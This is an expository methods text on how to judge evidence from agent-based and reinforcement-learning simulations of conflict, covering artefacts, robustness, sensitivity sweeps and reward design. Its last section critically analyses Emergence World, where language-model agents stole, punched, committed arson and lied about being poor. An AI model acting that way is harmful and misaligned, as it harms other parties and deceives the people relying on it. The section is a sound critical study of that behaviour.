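| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour is possible | Agents can learn to attack rivals without earning points for it | One working example, and a check for programming errors |
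| A factor pushes one way | A higher reward for wins leads to more fighting | Several reward values, several seeds at each, and the same trend under other settings |
| A change happens at a threshold | Fighting takes over once a win is worth a fifth of a brick | Closely spaced values around the change, and tests of what moves it |
| Real groups behave this way | Human groups fight more when the spoils are larger | Payoffs measured in real groups, and predictions checked against data that nobody used to build the model |

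One version of Gathering in which unrewarded aggression appeared was enough for Leibo and colleagues to show that it is possible. Showing that a behaviour can't arise is much harder, because peaceful agents may just not have learned to aim.

A claim about the direction of a factor's effect has to hold when other settings change, because the same factor can have opposite effects, as the cost of conflict did in Hawk-Dove and Gathering. Thresholds are even less likely to hold. In the example of kills and apples, discounting alone moved the break-even ratio from 12.5 to about 53, so neither number is much use outside that example. The rule behind both numbers, that agents switch when fighting yields more than gathering over the same time, is more likely to apply elsewhere.

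Extra runs make the researcher surer of what the simulation does, but they can't establish a claim about real groups. Matching one real observation adds little support, because a designer who can freely set a reward weight can often reproduce whatever rate of fighting an anthropologist has recorded. Grimm, Revilla and colleagues (2005), in *Pattern-Oriented Modeling of Agent-Based Complex Systems*, recommend comparing a model with several observed patterns at once. If a simulation tuned to the frequency of raids also reproduced their size, their timing and the age of the raiders, tuning would be a less likely explanation for the match.

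### Artefacts and robustness

*Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes two ways in which a simulation can mislead its developer. An error is a mismatch between what the developer thinks the program does and what it does. An artefact is a significant result that comes from an accessory assumption when the developer thinks it comes from a different one, even though the program works as intended. Accessory assumptions are those the program needs in order to run but the developer considers unimportant, while core assumptions are those the model exists to study.

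NEC-DAC may contain both an error and an artefact. If Williams believed that his code discounted rewards on every decision cycle, as his formula does, the mismatch between code and formula is an error. If the formula is what ran, and agents fought mainly because a discount factor of 0.75 made distant bricks almost worthless, a reader who attributed the fighting to rivalry over scarce bricks would be mistaking an artefact for a finding. Once somebody identified the cause, the fighting would be a result about impatience and no longer an artefact. Researchers can look for artefacts by replacing an accessory assumption with another reasonable one, keeping the core assumptions the same, and checking whether the result still holds.

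Biologists had a similar idea much earlier. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), Richard Levins proposed studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If the models agree, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

Michael Weisberg turned this into a procedure in *Robustness Analysis* (2006). The researcher collects a varied set of models, checks whether they produce the same result, and looks for the structure they have in common. The researcher then states that, all else being equal, the result will follow if that structure is present. The last step is to find out when this conditional fails.

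The finding that agents attack without being directly rewarded for it holds up fairly well under this procedure. It appears in Gathering, where neural networks learn from reward, in the evolving populations of Bejjani and colleagues, and in the equations of Garfinkel and Skaperdas. In all three, an attacker can keep much of what its victim had or would have gathered. In the NEC-DAC variant where fighting was rare, an attacker gained little for itself and gained it late. These cases suggest that agents can come to attack without a direct reward if they gain enough of what the victim loses, and gain it soon enough.

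Orzack and Sober (1993) objected to Levins's approach in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, arguing that agreement between models is weak evidence about the world unless at least one of them is known to be accurate. The models may agree because they share a mistake. Rivals can't sign a binding treaty in any of the three models above, for example, so those models can't show what groups with treaties would do.

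### When the designer tuned the fighting

Williams rewards wins to bring fighting back, and also lists attacking enemies, to disrupt the building of their tower, among the tribes' subtasks. If a designer keeps raising a reward until agents fight, the published version will contain fighting whatever is true of groups in general, so the fighting can't favour one theory over another. The same goes for peaceful behaviour when a designer adjusts penalties until it appears.

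The designer can reply that the finding is what happens once fighting exists. Medical researchers similarly infect mice to compare treatments, and the infection is not their finding. Much of Williams's work takes this approach, comparing tribes with different authority structures, including tribes with no commands, tribes in which anyone could command anyone, and hierarchies based on age or score. If both tribes in a match have the same reward for winning, that reward can't by itself explain why one of them does better.

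A result obtained with one set of weights can mislead if the designer chose those weights because they produced it. Suppose a designer tries six sets of weights and publishes the one in which hierarchy makes the most difference. Even if hierarchy has no effect, six independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, have a 26% chance of showing at least one apparent effect. The designer can avoid this problem by fixing the weights first and then running the comparison on new seeds.

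The reply also fails if the outcome is just a different description of the behaviour the weights were tuned to produce. Williams wanted some agents to specialise in combat, so if specialist fighters appear, that is partly his choice. An unexpected division of labour among the builders would be better evidence of self-organisation.

Even a fair comparison may hold only at one level of conflict. A chain of command might help a tribe that is often attacked but slow down a tribe at peace. If hierarchical tribes built eight more towers than their rivals when fights were common, but four fewer when fights were rare, it would be wrong to conclude that hierarchy helps in general, because it would help only when fights were common. A researcher can find this out only by running the comparison at several values of the combat reward.

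### Changing one setting or all of them

The simplest way to test how a result depends on its settings is one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. The researcher changes one setting from its baseline value, records the effect, and resets it before changing the next. This takes little computation and is easy to interpret, but it misses interactions between settings.

Here is an invented example with two settings, the reward for a win and the length of a loser's stun:

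| | Short stun | Long stun |
|---|---|---|
| Low reward | 0 attacks | 0 attacks |
| High reward | 0 attacks | 40 attacks |

When the reward is low and the stun is short, changing either setting alone has no effect, but changing both starts a war. A researcher who changed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Testing one setting at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of settings grows. In *How to avoid a perfunctory sensitivity analysis* (2010), Saltelli and Annoni point out that such tests stay inside a ball centred on the baseline. The ball fills 79% of the square of possible combinations when there are two settings, but 0.25% of the corresponding ten-dimensional cube when there are ten.

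Global sensitivity analysis varies all the settings together, usually by drawing many random combinations, and then works out how much of the variation in the result comes from each. A common measure is the first-order Sobol index:

S = Var(average result at each value of the setting) / Var(result)

If all four combinations in the table above are equally likely, the average is 10 attacks and the variance is 300. The average is 0 at the low reward and 20 at the high one. These two averages have a variance of 100, so the index for the reward is one third. The index for the stun is also one third. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the reward and the stun, which the one-at-a-time test missed.

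Both methods need several seeds for each combination, because two runs with identical settings can end differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* splits ten runs of one algorithm, which differ only in their seed, into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves differ enough to look like those of different algorithms.

The number of seeds also matters when some runs end in war and others in peace. If one run in ten turns violent, a researcher who uses five seeds has a 59% chance of seeing no violent runs. With 20 seeds, that chance is 12%.

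### A sweep for NEC-DAC

A sweep over seven combat-to-task ratios would supply the comparison that Williams's dissertation lacks:

| Points for a win | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for a brick | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Combat-to-task ratio | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Losing would deduct as many points as winning earns, so that combat stays zero-sum. With 20 seeds per ratio, the sweep has 140 trials. If each lasts a million simulated seconds, then at the speed Williams reports, 70 simulated seconds per real second, a trial takes about four hours and the whole sweep takes

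140 × 1,000,000 / 70 = 2,000,000 seconds

or about 23 days. Ten computers would finish in just over two days, and modern ones should be faster than those of 2006.

The rewards in the table also get larger as the ratio rises. The absolute values of the three rewards add up to 12 at a ratio of 0.1 and to 50 at a ratio of 2. To keep the sum at 12, the experimenter would multiply all three rewards at the highest ratio by 0.24, much as Tampuu and colleagues rescaled the rewards in Pong. Repeating a few ratios without rescaling would show whether the size of the rewards alone changes the results.

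The main plot would show attacks per agent per simulated hour against the ratio, with a separate dot for each trial. The dots are needed because an average of 30 attacks could come from 20 similar trials, or from ten with no attacks and ten with 60 each. A second plot would show bricks placed. A third would measure cooperation within the tribe by showing how often an agent fetches a brick that a tribe member has reported.

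Williams gave every agent a fixed lifespan and replaced it at death with a new agent whose networks started with random weights, so at any moment some of the fighting comes from agents that have learned nothing yet. Attacks by new agents should be counted separately. If attacks depended on the reward ratio among older agents but not among new ones, learning would probably explain the difference.

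With 20 seeds, the 95% interval for the average at each ratio extends about 0.47 standard deviations either way, compared with 1.24 for five seeds. Twenty seeds are enough to establish a trend but not to locate a threshold. If fighting jumped between ratios of 0.2 and 0.5, the experimenter could test five more ratios in that range with 20 seeds each, which would take another 100 trials, or 17 days.

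The next step would be to repeat the sweep with a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.75. Distant bricks would then keep more of their value, so if the formula describes what the agents learn, any jump should move to a higher ratio. Testing every combination of seven ratios, three discount factors, three stun lengths and three numbers of bricks would take 3,780 trials and 625 days on one computer, so researchers usually sample such combinations at random.

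### Weights fitted to one kind of learner

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how people choose reward weights in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Experts typically adjust the weights, train an agent, check its performance and adjust again. Computational experiments confirmed that this process can overfit a reward function to one learning algorithm and its settings, so the rewards that work best for one learner may not work best for another. The researchers found the same kind of overfitting when they watched experts design rewards.

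The experts worked on a small task called Hungry Thirsty. The agent should spend as much time as possible fed, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different places. The experts had to assign a reward to each combination of hunger and thirst. They tended to rank these combinations by how good each one seemed, although an agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time.

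Rewards that rank an agent's conditions sensibly can still favour unintended behaviour. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step when fed, 0.5 when hungry but not thirsty, and nothing when both hungry and thirsty. An agent that travels between food and water might be fed 30% of the time and spend 35% in each of the other two conditions, averaging 0.475 points per step. An agent that stays by the water and never eats would average 0.5.

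If Williams's weights suited his learning rule in this way, another rule could produce much more or much less fighting with the same rewards of 10 points and 1 point. Two papers from January 2026 show that cooperation is also sensitive to choices that many designers would consider technical.

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. All the agents shared one neural network. The payoffs were 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1 + D for defecting against a cooperator and −D for cooperating with a defector, so a larger D makes defection more tempting and cooperation riskier. The agents explored by choosing actions with some randomness, controlled by a temperature setting that fell during 95,000 training steps.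 The researchers then measured cooperation over 5,000 steps without learning.

Cooperation collapsed when agents explored more during training, and the collapse was worst where the payoffs favoured defection most. Dividing the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network, reduced the problem. So did giving the network data on how far training had progressed and how much agents were exploring. Cooperation also did better when agents were connected in a grid than when they were connected at random. None of these changes altered the payoffs, so a researcher who had tried only one exploration temperature could easily have attributed to the payoffs an effect that came from exploration.

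Temperature and reward scale are closely linked. If the better of two actions has an estimated value that is higher by d, and the temperature is τ, the agent picks it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d/τ))

With d = 0.5 and τ = 1, this probability is 62%. If the designer multiplies all payoffs by ten and the estimates grow in proportion, d becomes 5 and the probability rises to 99%. The agents then explore far less, even though the dilemma is the same.

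The other paper, by Altmann and colleagues, gives an exact condition for when rescaling payoffs breaks one method of encouraging cooperation. Agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x, and cooperation in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma requires x to be at least both P − S and (T − R)/3. With payoffs of R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2, a token worth 1 is enough. If the designer multiplies the payoffs by ten, the token has to be worth 10, and agents that still exchange tokens worth 1 again have a reason to defect.

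Altmann and colleagues propose a method that computes the exchange from differences between the agents' rewards. In the simplest case, a defector and the cooperator it exploits swap payoffs, so the defector gets S and the cooperator gets T. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, at any scale. The proof concerns incentives and doesn't guarantee that learning agents will cooperate.

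### Altruism and war

Some simulations of this kind support very large claims. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles asked why people make sacrifices for their own group and are hostile to others, when both seem to put an individual at a disadvantage. Their agents inherit two traits, which gives four types:

| | Altruist | Non-altruist |
|---|---|---|
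| **Parochial** | Helps its group and fights outsiders | Is hostile to outsiders but leaves the fighting to others |
| **Tolerant** | Helps its group and deals peacefully with outsiders | Deals peacefully with outsiders and doesn't help its group |

An altruist gives up some of its own payoff to produce a larger benefit that its whole group shares. Tolerant agents gain from peaceful contact with other groups, such as trade. Parochial agents forgo these gains and make hostile encounters more likely. Such encounters can turn into wars, which the group with more parochial altruists tends to win. Fighters risk death, and descendants of the winners replace some of the losers. Payoffs determine how many offspring an agent leaves, so the traits spread by evolution, not by learning within a lifetime.

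Choi and Bowles concluded that neither altruism nor parochialism would have survived alone under the conditions early humans probably faced, but that the two could have evolved together by promoting war. Their simulated populations tended to spend long periods either with many parochial altruists and frequent wars, or with mostly tolerant non-altruists and few wars.

A simplified calculation shows how the result depends on the payoffs. Suppose two groups are the same size, with 60% fighters in one and 20% in the other, and fighters leave 10% fewer offspring than the rest of their group. Without war, the average share of fighters falls from 40% to 37.9% in a generation. If the first group wins a war and its offspring replace a fraction of the second, that fraction must be about 11% to keep the average at 40%, or about 23% if fighters leave 20% fewer offspring. If both groups start with 40%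 fighters, war can't raise the average, because the winners' offspring are no more likely to be fighters than the people they replace. Migration makes groups more alike, so it should weaken the effect of war.

Choi and Bowles also ran the simulation with different parameter values and found the joint outcome over a range of them. These tests kept the same rules, including the rule that only parochial altruists fight. A separately built model offers some support on that point. In *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery* (2008), Lehmann and Feldman modelled the willingness to start wars and the ability to win them as two inherited male traits, with territory and mates as the prizes. They found that selection for both traits could be strong even in large groups.

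In *The evolutionary interplay of intergroup conflict and altruism in humans* (2014), Hannes Rusch argued that a modeller's assumptions about how wars work and how often they happen can unintentionally give fighters a direct benefit or make group members close relatives. Behaviour that looks like altruism towards the group may then spread because it helps the fighter or its kin. In Galán and colleagues' terms, part of the result could be an artefact of the rules for war.

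Others disagree about the facts behind the model. Bowles (2009) estimated in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* that war caused about 14% of deaths in the societies for which he found data. Fry and Söderberg (2013) examined 148 killings in 21 mobile forager societies in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands and Implications for the Origins of War*. Lone individuals committed more than half of them, and about two thirds resulted from accidents, family disputes, executions within the group or personal motives. If war was that uncommon among early humans, the mechanism could still be logically sound but would have had less effect.

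The simulation is good evidence that altruism and hostility can evolve together through war. The claim that they did so in humans rests mostly on evidence about how often early groups fought, how many people died and how much the groups differed, and more simulations can't supply that evidence.

### Language-model agents that turned to crime

Simulations with language models raise the same questions in a different form, because the agents arrive already trained and their incentives lie in written instructions and the rules of the world. The best-known example from 2026 is Emergence World, a simulated town built by the company Emergence AI. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, describe five copies of the town, each with ten agents, that ran for 15 days. One model controlled all the agents in each of four towns, and the fifth had a mixture. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*,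 the company's own summary, gives these totals for punches, thefts and arson:

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

The crime totals depend on how long the agents lived. The Grok town lasted only about four days, but it averaged about 46 crimes per day, as did the Gemini town. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but also did little to stay alive, and all of them died within a week. Accounts also differ on the count for the mixed town, where Akkil and colleagues attribute 237 violations to individual agents, not 352.

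Punching and theft earned no points, but agents could gain from both. Agents needed energy to live and had to spend credits to recharge it. Each began with 3 credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved grants. A thief took all the victim's credits, up to 10. Agents also had to maintain their "influence", and the ways to restore it listed in their instructions included punching and intimidating others, writing blogs, and getting proposals accepted. The same passage stated that physical violence was criminal.

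Some of the assigned roles also encouraged crime. The designers instructed the "conflict mediator" to create productive conflict, including through physical confrontations, and the "intel specialist" to take what it could. Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas. The designers therefore made crime available and useful, much as Williams did with combat, so the crimes some agents committed show only that such behaviour is possible under these conditions.

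The comparison between models is more informative, because the instructions and rules were the same in every town. The incentives alone can't have been enough to cause crime, since the Claude agents faced them for 15 days without committing any. But the models rank differently when compared by lies about being poor. Checks against the town's credit records confirmed 18 such lies by Claude agents who held unspent credits, more than in any other town.

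According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers attribute the crimes to the time the agents had to develop distinct personalities. This explanation doesn't fit the Grok town well, because fighting began there within hours and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

Emergence AI also concludes from the mixed town, where agents running on Claude did commit crimes, that safety is a property of the whole population and not only of the model. The evidence for this is thin. The two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, and all three were by one agent, Kade. It threatened another agent once and stole from it twice, after that agent had burned down its home and the library.

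Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude town and 4,122 in the mixed one. If its three violations had been spread at random across these actions, all three would have fallen in the mixed town a third of the time. Kade may also have been responding to an attack that it never faced in the Claude town, rather than adopting its neighbours' norms. The Grok agents changed more, from violations in 4.6% of their actions to 0.4%, but there were only three of them in the one mixed town.

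Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and say the broad pattern was consistent, but they report only one representative run per town. They present their observations as illustrations of what the platform can reveal, and make no causal claims about the models or statistical claims about which is better. They also used cheaper versions of each company's models, so the flagship versions might behave differently. Emergence AI repeats the caveat about causes, but concludes in the same post that neural networks alone offer no reliable way to keep such agents within bounds, which is too broad a conclusion to draw from one published run per town.

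Instructions can shift behaviour much as reward weights do. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes a study called TerraLingua, in which researchers encouraged agents in a simulated world to be more creative. The agents produced more written artefacts at first, but put less effort into gathering resources, and their society became less stable.

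A sweep for Emergence World would vary the wording of the instructions as well as the numbers. One version could remove punching from the list of ways to restore influence, another could cap thefts at 1 credit instead of 10, and a third could do both. Running the original and these three versions ten times with each of the four models would take 160 towns. If crime among the Gemini agents fell sharply when punching no longer restored influence, the instructions would explain much of it. If crime stayed the same, the model would be the more likely cause.
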